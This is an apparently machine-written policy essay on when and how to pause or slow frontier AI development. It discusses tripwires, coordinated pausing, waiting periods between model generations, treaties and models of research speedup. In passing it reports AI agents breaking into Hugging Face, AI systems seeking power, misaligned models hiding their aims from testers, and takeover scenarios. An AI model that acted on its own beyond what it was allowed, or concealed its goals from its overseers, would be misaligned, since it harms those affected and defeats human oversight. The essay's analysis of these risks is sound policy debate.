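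Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thinks the framework will eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. In the meantime, he suggests that companies include escape clauses that let them abandon a commitment if a developer that ignored it came close to building more capable models. These clauses protect a careful company from losing to a careless one, but they also make its commitment less binding as competition increases.

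### Is faster AI research a good tripwire?

Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a tripwire. The table compares how well two of his six candidates, advice on weapons and the acceleration of AI research, meet these criteria.

| Criterion | Expert advice on weapons | AI that accelerates AI research |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible way for the capability to put society at risk | Many more people could make a weapon | Dangerous abilities, or a decisive lead for one country, could arrive before anyone had prepared |
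| Protections that are difficult to provide | Models that resist every trick, and weights that terrorists cannot steal | Security against foreign spies, a way to detect AI systems that seek power, and international coordination |
| Very high potential damage: a real chance of more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion | Trillions of dollars, judging by COVID-19 | Possibly extreme, but "speculative and highly debatable" |
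| A description that can guide the design of limit evals | Volunteers try a safe task of equal difficulty | Models try real research tasks, and developers track whether progress accelerates |
| A chance of arriving relatively soon | A model would only have to match a human adviser | Developers are probably pursuing it |

Karnofsky defines the research tripwire as either AI that can do all the work of a top company's main capability research teams at a similar cost, or AI that dramatically accelerates progress, by any mechanism, compared with 2022–24. The criterion about timing looks much easier to meet than when he wrote, because METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there. The criterion about protections is also easy to meet, because Karnofsky would ideally want a plan for AI systems with dangerous goals that has wide support among alignment researchers,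 and no such plan exists.

Faster AI research would cause harm only through what it produced, such as help with weapons, better hacking or AI systems that pursue their own aims. A supporter of waiting can reasonably propose to put tripwires on those abilities rather than on the speed of research.

But Karnofsky's damage criterion includes a condition that supports the case for halting when AI speeds up research. He counts only damage that would remain high after society had responded to the first signs of trouble. He excludes fraud, for example, because early cases might lead banks to invest in better detection before the losses grew too large. Very fast research could leave too little time for such responses, since abilities that would have arrived years apart could arrive almost together. The case for a research tripwire is therefore that the other tripwires need time to work. How much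 this matters depends on how much research speeds up. If research went twice as fast, two years of warning would shrink to one, which may still be enough to build protections. If it went ten times as fast, the same warning would last about ten weeks.

AI research only partly meets the criterion about testing. Volunteers in a laboratory either complete the task or fail, but a research project can take months to show whether it was a good idea, and may need a lot of computing power. Karnofsky also suggests watching directly for AI research speeding up. This could catch AI that helps in ways a human researcher wouldn't, but only once the speedup had begun. He also argues that testing this ability could give warning of similar skills in robotics or surveillance, because companies are especially likely to train their models to do AI research, so that ability may appear first.

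An if-then commitment can therefore include a research milestone. Many people who prefer to wait for evidence would still object, because reaching the milestone would show only that research had become faster. But the commitment would let a developer continue if it already had the protections, which is close to what Forethought proposes.

### Coordinated pausing

An if-then commitment applies to one developer, whose competitors can carry on. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose a way for frontier developers to stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

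1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls, such as releasing it in stages.
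5. Developers resume work only when they reach a safety threshold, which might be more demanding than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett would like a legal requirement eventually but find the shared auditor particularly promising for now. The auditor would apply the same tests and standards to every company. It could also tell the other companies when one fails a test, so that they don't have to discuss it themselves, which might reduce the risk of breaking competition law.

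Alaga and Schuett want the threshold for a pause to be very high, because a pause is so intrusive that it may be appropriate only where acting after the harm would not be enough. But a high threshold makes it more likely that a dangerous model will fall below it, and they do not say where to set it. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That wording is easy to agree with because it does not specify how dangerous is sufficient, which is where people disagree.

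Like Amodei, Alaga and Schuett expect safety research to be more useful once researchers have a dangerous model to study. They acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, since nobody has tried it. They also warn that companies could abuse it. A trailing company might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leading company might dishonestly trigger one to hold back its competitors.

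Alaga and Schuett conclude that a pause has to slow capabilities research itself, because developers could otherwise save up better methods during the pause and apply them all at once afterwards. A halt triggered by a test for weapons advice might therefore also have to restrict AI research, including research done by AI.

### Who decides that the danger is real

A company that has to stop when it finds danger has a reason not to find it. Anthropic's experience suggests that this problem is serious. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy in February 2026 partly because the old version had created this incentive. Reaching the higher capability thresholds would have required very costly protections or even a pause, so the company stood to gain by not declaring that it had reached them. Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was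 that it would fall behind if it slowed down while others did not, and that less responsible developers might then lead the field.

Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and the new version drops the company's earlier commitment to pause on its own if protections are missing. Karnofsky, who had done much to promote if-then commitments, led the work on the new version. An outside auditor would reduce the incentive to overlook danger, but a company that expects to lose a race by stopping would still have a reason to continue.

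The evidence can also stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule requiring proof of safety would have taken effect at the start of that period, but one requiring proof of danger still would not have by the end. The choice between these rules can matter more than the choice of which capability they cover. Karnofsky's buffer and limit evals move a commitment closer to requiring proof of safety, which means stopping earlier.

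### Conditional pauses as a compromise

Some people support conditional pauses even though they would prefer to stop immediately. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at more than 10 per cent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI relatively soon, on something like the current path. But he did not think enough people agreed with him to bring about a well-designed global pause. He worried that campaigning for one might produce a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs, during which companies could still buy more chips and improve their algorithms, then race ahead when it ended.

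He thought a conditional pause could win support from people who found the dangers far-fetched, people who expected safety research to keep up, and people whose priority was keeping the United States ahead. He also pointed out that agreeing on some conditions for a pause does not rule out others. Once governments and companies had accepted that they must prepare for a pause, they could revise the conditions.

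Conditional pauses also don't require anyone to give up something they are already doing, and they let researchers study more capable models before development stops. But they are harder to explain to the public than a simple call to stop, and they have more details for companies to manipulate. They also work only if the tests detect danger early enough. If one model could pass comfortably and the next could be too dangerous to contain, the condition would not trigger a pause in time.

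### Stopping at a test result or at actual harm

Waiting for a dangerous test result is different from waiting until someone gets hurt. People release most new products, watch for harm, and fix or withdraw the ones that cause it. This works well when the early harms are small and the product is easy to withdraw. Karnofsky accepts that reacting to harm may be best for some AI risks too, especially those that are hard to predict and build up through many small incidents.

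Responding only after harm appears works much less well for a weapon that could cause a pandemic, because the first harm might be the catastrophe. A company also cannot withdraw a model after someone has stolen its weights. For these dangers, most people who want to wait for evidence mean evidence from tests.

But a halt triggered by a test is partly pre-emptive. When volunteers complete a harmless laboratory task with a model's help, nobody has made a weapon. The developer stops because it predicts that the same help would work for a real weapon, that someone would want to use it that way, and that existing controls on materials would not stop them. If the developer halts at a buffer before the tripwire, it also predicts that a model near the tripwire will soon reach it.

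Supporters of capability tests and supporters of research milestones are therefore both willing to act on a forecast, but they disagree about which early sign is reliable enough. A test showing that an AI has weapons capabilities is less likely to be a false alarm because it is close to the harm, but it leaves less time to respond. A research milestone may leave more time, but more things have to happen before it leads to harm, and any of them might not. A weapons test also points to one danger, while faster research could lead to several, including some that nobody has thought to test for.

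### The case against any limit before harm

Others reject limits based on forecasts. Karnofsky mentions critics who think that weighing an innovation's costs and benefits in advance will never be useful, because its effects are too hard to predict. One reader of *We're Not Ready* compared the fear of AI to a claim that an asteroid will wipe out humanity within a year. The reader argued that an asteroid could at least be seen through a telescope, while the AI scenarios depend on "wild leaps of faith and successive assumptions that build on each other".

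The objection is right that the argument for danger depends on several things all happening, and this is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the danger. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the scenario has only about a 17 per cent chance. But 17 per cent would still justify expensive precautions against a large enough catastrophe. The objection is decisive only if the probabilities are much lower, or if the precautions cost more than they save.

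The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI may transform society as electricity and the internet did, and they count those as normal technologies too. They reject treating AI as "a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". They are describing AI today, predicting what it will be in the foreseeable future, and recommending how governments and the public should treat it.

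A central part of their reasoning is that a technology changes the world only as fast as people learn to use it. Narayanan gives the example of ChatGPT's more advanced models. OpenAI's chief executive said that less than 1 per cent of free users and less than 7 per cent of paying users were using them on a given day. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan's answer to the idea that AI research might be different: "We don't think the arrival of recursive self-improvement", if it happened, "will be an exception to these patterns."

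The labour market gives this view some support. The journalist Derek Thompson, who praises Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to automation. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from beginning to end. If AI's effects continue to arrive this slowly, governments will have time to respond to each problem as it appears, and a halt at a research milestone would delay AI's benefits for little gain.

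A critic writing in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting this too. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

A better objection is that slow adoption by the public reveals little about adoption within AI companies. Speeding up AI research requires only a few thousand people to change how they work, and many of them already have. Limited computing power and the time experiments take are better reasons to doubt a fast takeoff than slow public adoption. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about harm that AI systems cause by acting on their own, as when agents broke into Hugging Face, because such harm doesn't require the public to learn how to use them.

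## Two rival answers: slow the loop, or stop now

Supporters of research milestones and supporters of danger tests both expect frontier development to continue until some future event gives a reason to stop it. Two other groups would act now. One, whose best-known member is Amodei, would let companies keep training new models but make them wait before using each one to help build the next. The other wants companies and governments to halt development immediately, because its members believe a promise to stop later lets developers continue until disaster is close.

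### The open letter and Amodei's proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *should we pace ai self improvement*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter from their official accounts. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

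The signatories asked for the means to slow down, without saying how fast is too fast or who should decide. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps towards an answer. Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

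Amodei's November essay turned these steps into principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points.

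The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and it comes closest to a pre-emptive halt.

### How a waiting period works

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the central passage of Amodei's proposal and then attacks it. Olle Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who thinks AI may well kill everyone. In the passage, Amodei calls recursive self-improvement a wide spectrum. He considers uses such as writing code to filter data unremarkable, but he thinks AI may soon be capable of full recursive self-improvement and that any company attempting it would be doing something dangerous.

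He proposes a waiting period as a middle course between these extremes. After training a frontier model significantly more capable than existing ones, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account on a conservative opinion site, adds that safety work would probably have a narrow exemption. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction.

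Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experimental version of this. According to The Straits Times, Amodei told readers that the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

A waiting period matters more as development gets faster. Suppose a company can start work on a new generation only once the previous model is available to help. The table shows how many generations it could develop in a year if it did nothing useful during each wait.

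| Time needed to develop one generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| One month | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| One week | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait between generations removes about 13 per cent of a year's generations when each takes three months, and two thirds when each takes a week. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however quickly AI systems worked.

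To follow a waiting period, a company needs to know only when training ended and whether anyone has since used the model for capabilities research. It does not need the months of data on research speedup that Forethought's measured warning sign requires. Evaluators inside the company could look for capabilities research in its records of who used the model and for what, although they would still have to judge which projects counted as safety work.

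But the table overstates the delay, because a company's staff and older AI models can keep working on its next model during the wait. Companies also overlap their projects. Anthropic's share prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the next model is already in training when the previous one is finished, the wait might not delay it at all.

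A waiting period also doesn't limit how much better each generation is. Suppose AI shortens development to a month, and each generation brings as much progress as a year used to. With a 90-day wait, the company would still make three years of progress in one. That is faster than the 2.3x research speedup implied by Forethought's danger threshold. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety organisation CivAI, similarly says that Amodei's policies would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line", and that nothing in them would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

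### Which models have to wait

A waiting period requires a rule for which models count. Amodei's proposed law would cover models significantly more capable than their predecessors, while Anthropic's own rule covers each model that advances the frontier. If companies decided which models qualified, one could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none was significantly more capable. If an agency decided, it would need to test models quickly, because a verdict three weeks after training would be too late to enforce a 14-day wait. It is also unclear when the wait should start for a company that keeps training a model after putting it to use.

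The amount of computation used in training would be simpler to check. But as methods improve, companies can train more capable models with the same computation, so a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Hot Air reproduces a complaint that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 calculations. Today's leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and California and New York set their limits at 10^26. The complaint is about an earlier draft, so it does not show what Amodei would choose for a waiting period. But if legislators used 10^25, they could force smaller companies to wait over models far behind the frontier that had little chance of starting a takeoff.

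### Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. More generally, he thinks the size of the danger depends on how people build AI. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

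Amodei also thinks a leading company can improve the rest of the industry. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He says this works best for a company at the front, which implies that a company that stopped would lose much of its influence. He acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

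The argument about authoritarian states is much weaker against a pause that China also observed than against pausing alone, and Anthropic itself has suggested something similar. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's call in June for the option to pause was loosely modeled on treaties limiting intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. He suspects the answer is no, in which case Amodei's objection depends on his other two reasons.

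The argument from benefits has some force, because if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a long pause would lead to many preventable deaths. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But current AI models can already help with medical research, so only part of the benefit depends on building better ones. A pause would also delay the remaining benefits, while a catastrophe could destroy them permanently.

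His confidence that companies can build AI safely is harder to assess because, as Zvi points out, he doesn't explain it. Anthropic's promise to stop if it changed its mind amounts to an unusual kind of reactive halt, triggered by the company's own opinion. Anthropic's pre-release tests have already missed severe misalignment, which is a reason to doubt that the company would change its mind in time.

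The concern about China also counts against long waiting periods. Freedom Bunker notes that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American companies. If each 90-day wait delayed them by the full 90 days, three waits would delay them by nine months, enough to use up most or all of the American lead. Amodei thinks the United States has room for reasonable precautions because it can hold China back in other ways, such as restricting its access to advanced chips. That is a good answer, but it would also justify a single nine-month pause.

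### Preparing to slow down

Fist and Khan take a position between the open letter and its sceptics. They don't know whether companies are close to fully automating AI research, or how much that would speed up progress. But they think the dangers are plausible enough that the United States should prepare now, using measures that would do little harm if the dangers turned out to be small.

One of those dangers is that a single company could gain too much power. AI companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If research sped up, the same delay would leave the public much further behind, and a company could gain a large advantage in hacking, persuasion or business.

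Fist and Khan's main argument for preparing early is political. If automated research became frightening, voters would demand action and politicians might pass whatever law was available, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. A ban would slow AI research, but it would also take computing power away from medicine, industry and safety work. A government that had already chosen its targets could shift resources away from dangerous research and towards these uses.

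The preparations they propose include:

- making companies disclose more about how far they have automated their research
- building up the government's own expertise
- developing technology that lets countries check each other's AI work
- strengthening society against new threats, for example by using AI to fix weaknesses in widely used software
- keeping open the possibility of international agreement.

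These measures would mostly shorten the delay before a slowdown. A government that already had inspectors, information and a way to verify compliance could order one much sooner than a government that had to create them during a crisis. The measures would also make it easier to agree on thresholds beforehand, because people who doubt that AI can automate research would expect the thresholds never to be reached.

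Fist and Khan also want to extend the American lead over other countries, to give the United States more time to manage the risks. A reader objected that this seems to require the rapid capabilities work that pacing is supposed to limit. The two aims conflict if the United States extends its lead by speeding up research at home, but not if it does so by restricting chip exports. The ability to slow down also helps only if someone decides to use it. The open letter does not specify when that should happen, and Fist and Khan leave the thresholds to later analysis.

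### Häggström's sum

In an earlier post about Amodei's September essay, Häggström imagined driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. He compared Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50, and said the only sensible thing is to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

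He supports this with a sum. Suppose that once recursive self-improvement takes off, there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. Waiting 14 days after each generation would delay the catastrophe by

6 × 14 = 84 days

or a little under three months. Häggström says he would normally be delighted to gain three months of life, but Anthropic could choose to abandon the project altogether.

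He states the first two of the following assumptions himself, and the rest are implicit:

1. **There are six generations left.** He chose this number to be generous and says it may be a gross overestimate. With three generations, the delay would be 42 days.
2. **Nothing useful happens during the wait.** No research continues, and no unused chips or ideas build up that would make the next generation arrive faster. If work continued at half speed, the delay would also halve.
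3. **Every wait delays the next generation in full.** Overlapping projects would reduce the delay.
4. **The wait stays at 14 days.** With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the same six generations would give 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months.
5. **No competitor gets there first.** If one did, Anthropic's waiting would not delay the catastrophe at all.
6. **The extra days are the only benefit.** Nobody uses them to make the next model safer.

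Most of these assumptions make the delay look longer than it would be, so the calculation is a fair criticism of the 14-day wait as a way of gaining time. The last assumption does not fit Amodei's purpose, which is to let people study a new model before it helps build another. Fourteen days might be useful for that, since Claude Sonnet 5 needed only about 60 hours to improve a stronger model's behaviour in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But the wait is much less useful against a model that hides its aims, because people may need months to notice the problem.

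Häggström also objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless his competitors have to do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do.

### Stopping by treaty or by law

With a treaty, no company or country would have to stop alone. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs, ban research that brings superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) closer, and track AI chips to check that members comply. The group thinks this would prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it now, but that new methods of building AI could make it less effective. The longer countries wait, the more they may have to monitor. The draft's main weakness, as the group acknowledges, is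 that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

Another proposal, known as Plan A, would slow AI development through an agreement between the United States and China that does not rely on trust. The blogger Scott Alexander defends its monitoring rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. AI chip factories, companies that buy the chips and data centres that house them would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the programs they claimed to run. Eventually, built-in software would let either country stop the chips at any time.

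Critics have called this a global surveillance state. Alexander replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax similarly, by registering factories and inspecting pharmacies, and a month's supply still costs about $14. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that such monitoring is oppressive, but a weaker one to the claim that a pause is infeasible. American inspectors enforce American drug laws, whereas Plan A requires two rival powers to let each other switch off their data centres, using software that is not yet in place.

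In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal rules. The pause would not require evidence that a particular model was dangerous, and it would apply whether or not China stopped too.

### The dispute over stopping alone

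Many people who would welcome a treaty disagree about what to do without one. Alexander calls the view that careful people should stop anyway SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and argues against it in *Against SURA*. By his definition, which Zvi quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, AI companies that take the danger of misalignment seriously must stop even if their competitors continue, employees who take it seriously should quit, and countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

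Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, but he thinks it will probably not happen. Without one, he thinks much of humanity's hope depends on careful companies, with staff who care about alignment, being ahead when AI becomes dangerous. He calls this fallback Plan C. If those companies close and their most worried employees leave, the careless companies will lead the race.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik 2026), Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes a Plan C in which careful companies race to build the largest lead they can, then agree to pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They use the time to make one AI system as safe as possible, and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin objects that this is in practice the same as the plan of people who want their own side to win, since both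 involve building powerful AI quickly because the builders trust themselves more than anyone else. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, but if every company believed it was the careful one, all of them would race.

The same objection applies to any rule for stopping in the future. If companies know they will have to halt at a certain milestone, each has a reason to get there first, with the most chips and the best unused ideas. They also have to recognise the critical point when they reach it, and Häggström's driver in the fog cannot. The objection is strongest against a halt at the last safe moment, as in Plan C, and weaker against a research milestone well short of danger, because a company that slightly overshoots it can still stop in time.

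Alexander replied that a pause among the most careful companies was only his second choice, and accepted that they might fail to agree on one. He compared a unilateral stop to Ukraine surrendering because war is evil, or to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and answers with comparisons in which joining the race is itself the threat. In one, a militia plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards, but the government would arrest the militia as well as the cartels.

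The choice between these comparisons depends largely on how much safer the careful company's AI would be. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful one does and 50 per cent if the careless one does. (Alexander gives a really good version of Plan C at least a 90 per cent chance of working.) If both race, the overall risk is 30 per cent. If the careful company stops, the risk rises to 50 per cent, unless its example leads to a worldwide pause that reduces the risk to, say, 5 per cent. Stopping is then better only if it raises the chance of a worldwide pause by more than about 44 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one company.

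Now suppose the careful company's AI would be only slightly safer, with a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe. Stopping is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a worldwide pause by about six percentage points, which is much easier to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it extremely implausible that a company could solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. If he is right, this second calculation is closer to the truth. Neither calculation counts the time lost because the careful company's own work speeds up the race, and that loss is another reason to stop.

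Zvi sees several ways the risk under Plan C could exceed 90 per cent, including poor work inside the companies and bad plans for using an AI system that did behave as intended, though he is uncertain about all of this. He agrees with Alexander that people should work for a worldwide pause while preparing for its failure, but they disagree about resignations. Zvi thinks that employees who quit and warn the public make a worldwide pause more likely, and that moderate pressure on companies to stop may help even if the pause never comes. He accepts that extreme pressure could make Plan C less likely to succeed. The practical dispute is therefore smaller than it seems from the slogans, since a few resignations are very different from every careful employee leaving at once.

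### How close each answer comes to a pre-emptive halt

Supporters of a waiting period and supporters of a pre-emptive halt agree that automated AI research needs limits before anyone gets hurt, even without proof that a particular model is dangerous. An agency could extend the waiting period, and a long enough extension would stop companies from using their newest models for capabilities research at all. But Amodei denies that automation is a reason to stop training new models, and he would let research accelerate as long as people had time to check each generation.

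People who want to stop now agree that visible harm may come too late to be a useful trigger. They doubt that anyone can choose the right milestone, or that companies will keep a promise to stop once they reach it. Anthropic's record supports the second doubt. The company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange with Amodei in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, gives that decision as one of his reasons to distrust it. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI adds that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent.

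## Would a halt triggered by observed danger come too late?

A reactive halt can work if companies make little progress between the first sign of danger and the halt taking effect. If they make years' worth of progress in that time, the models that exist when development stops could be far more dangerous than the one that prompted the halt.

### How much progress fits into a lag

The progress that companies make between a trigger and a stop is the research speedup added up over the lag. At a steady 2x, a three-month lag lets through six months of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the pace research would have without AI help. If the speedup changes during the lag, each month counts at its own speed:

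progress = ∫ *s*(*t*) d*t*, from the trigger to the stop

where *s*(*t*) is the speedup after *t* months.

Here is an illustrative example, which is not a forecast. Suppose AI already makes research twice as fast, and the part of the speed that AI adds doubles every five months:

*s*(*t*) = 1 + 2^(*t*/5)

The speedup is 2x at the start, 3x after five months, 5x after ten and 9x after fifteen. The five-month doubling is the median estimate that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave in 2026 for growth in coding uplift. His group has since shortened its forecasts, so he may now expect something faster. On the other hand, research speedup probably grows more slowly than coding uplift. The progress made in the first *T* months is

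*T* + 7.2 × (2^(*T*/5) − 1)

Now compare three halts, each of which takes three months to carry out once someone has decided that its condition is true.

1. **A halt at 2x.** Development stops at month 3, after 6.7 months of ordinary progress.
2. **A halt at 2x, sustained for six months.** The authorities wait to make sure that the speedup is not a lucky run of discoveries. Development stops at month 9, after about 27 months of ordinary progress.
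3. **A halt after harm.** The first serious harm occurs at month 12 and development stops at month 15, after about 65 months of ordinary progress. That is roughly the distance between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, and the best models of late 2025.

All three totals count progress from when the speedup reaches 2x. In the third case, companies make about 43 months of progress before the harm and another 23 during the lag. The same three-month lag allows more than three times as much progress as it did a year earlier, because research has become faster. To limit progress during the lag to 6.7 months, the authorities would have to stop development about one month after the harm.

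In the example, taking six months to check for a false alarm allows about 20 more months' worth of progress before the first halt.

### What happens if the speedup stops growing

A 9x speedup is a lot to expect within fifteen months. By Redwood Research's formula, a company with no additional computing power for experiments would need AI to make its staff about a hundred times as fast to reach it. A more cautious version of the example applies the five-month doubling to staff speed and uses the formula to calculate the speedup. It starts with staff 5.3 times as fast, which gives a 2x speedup, and the speedup reaches about 5.6x at month 15.

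The table compares both versions with two cases in which the speedup never grows.

| Speedup | Stop at month 3 | Stop at month 9 | Stop at month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows from 2x to 9x | 6.7 months of progress | 27 | 65 |
| Grows from 2x to 5.6x, limited by computing power | 6.6 | 25 | 52 |
| Stays at 2x | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Stays at 1.3x | 4 | 12 | 20 |

The limit on computing power makes little difference to the first halt and reduces the loss from the last one by about a fifth. A constant speedup makes much more difference. At 1.3x, stopping at month 15 instead of month 3 allows about 16 more months of progress, 12 of which would have happened in a year without AI's help. Anyone who expects a speedup like this can reasonably wait for evidence of danger, since waiting a year allows little more progress than it would for any other technology.

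Until recently, it was reasonable to expect AI to speed up AI research only modestly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The case against waiting for observed danger therefore depends on better AI and faster research reinforcing each other more strongly.

### Evidence that the loop is getting stronger

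The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which finds that Anthropic's progress is roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress by roughly 1.7x, and the company may already be close to the starting point of the example.

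A single increase in speed does not show that the speed will keep increasing. If Anthropic jumped to a faster pace when it began using Mythos Preview and has stayed there, the table's constant 2x row is the right one. Zvi accepts that one could argue this from Anthropic's released models alone, but he thinks the unreleased models refute it, because adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Those models are the newest, so a higher estimate suggests that the pace is still rising. But the increase is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate, and it depends on a few models that outsiders cannot test.

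METR's other findings also suggest that the pace is rising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI's contribution to the acceleration grew over time. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that AI would soon make bigger contributions on its own. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the analysis of these obstacles from the public version.

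METR's report supports Amodei's claim in September that AI was speeding up its own development. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, METR and Anthropic's leaders are both describing Anthropic, and its competitors may be getting more or less help from their models.

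### Evidence that the loop is still too weak to run away

Economists have asked a stricter question, which is whether the loop could keep accelerating without any help from outside. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

- how much AI software improves when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases, in effect, when AI models get better
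- how much better AI models get when the software improves.

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. If their product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even if companies add no researchers or chips. If it is less than 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless companies keep adding both.

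To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Because the gain has been rising recently, they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

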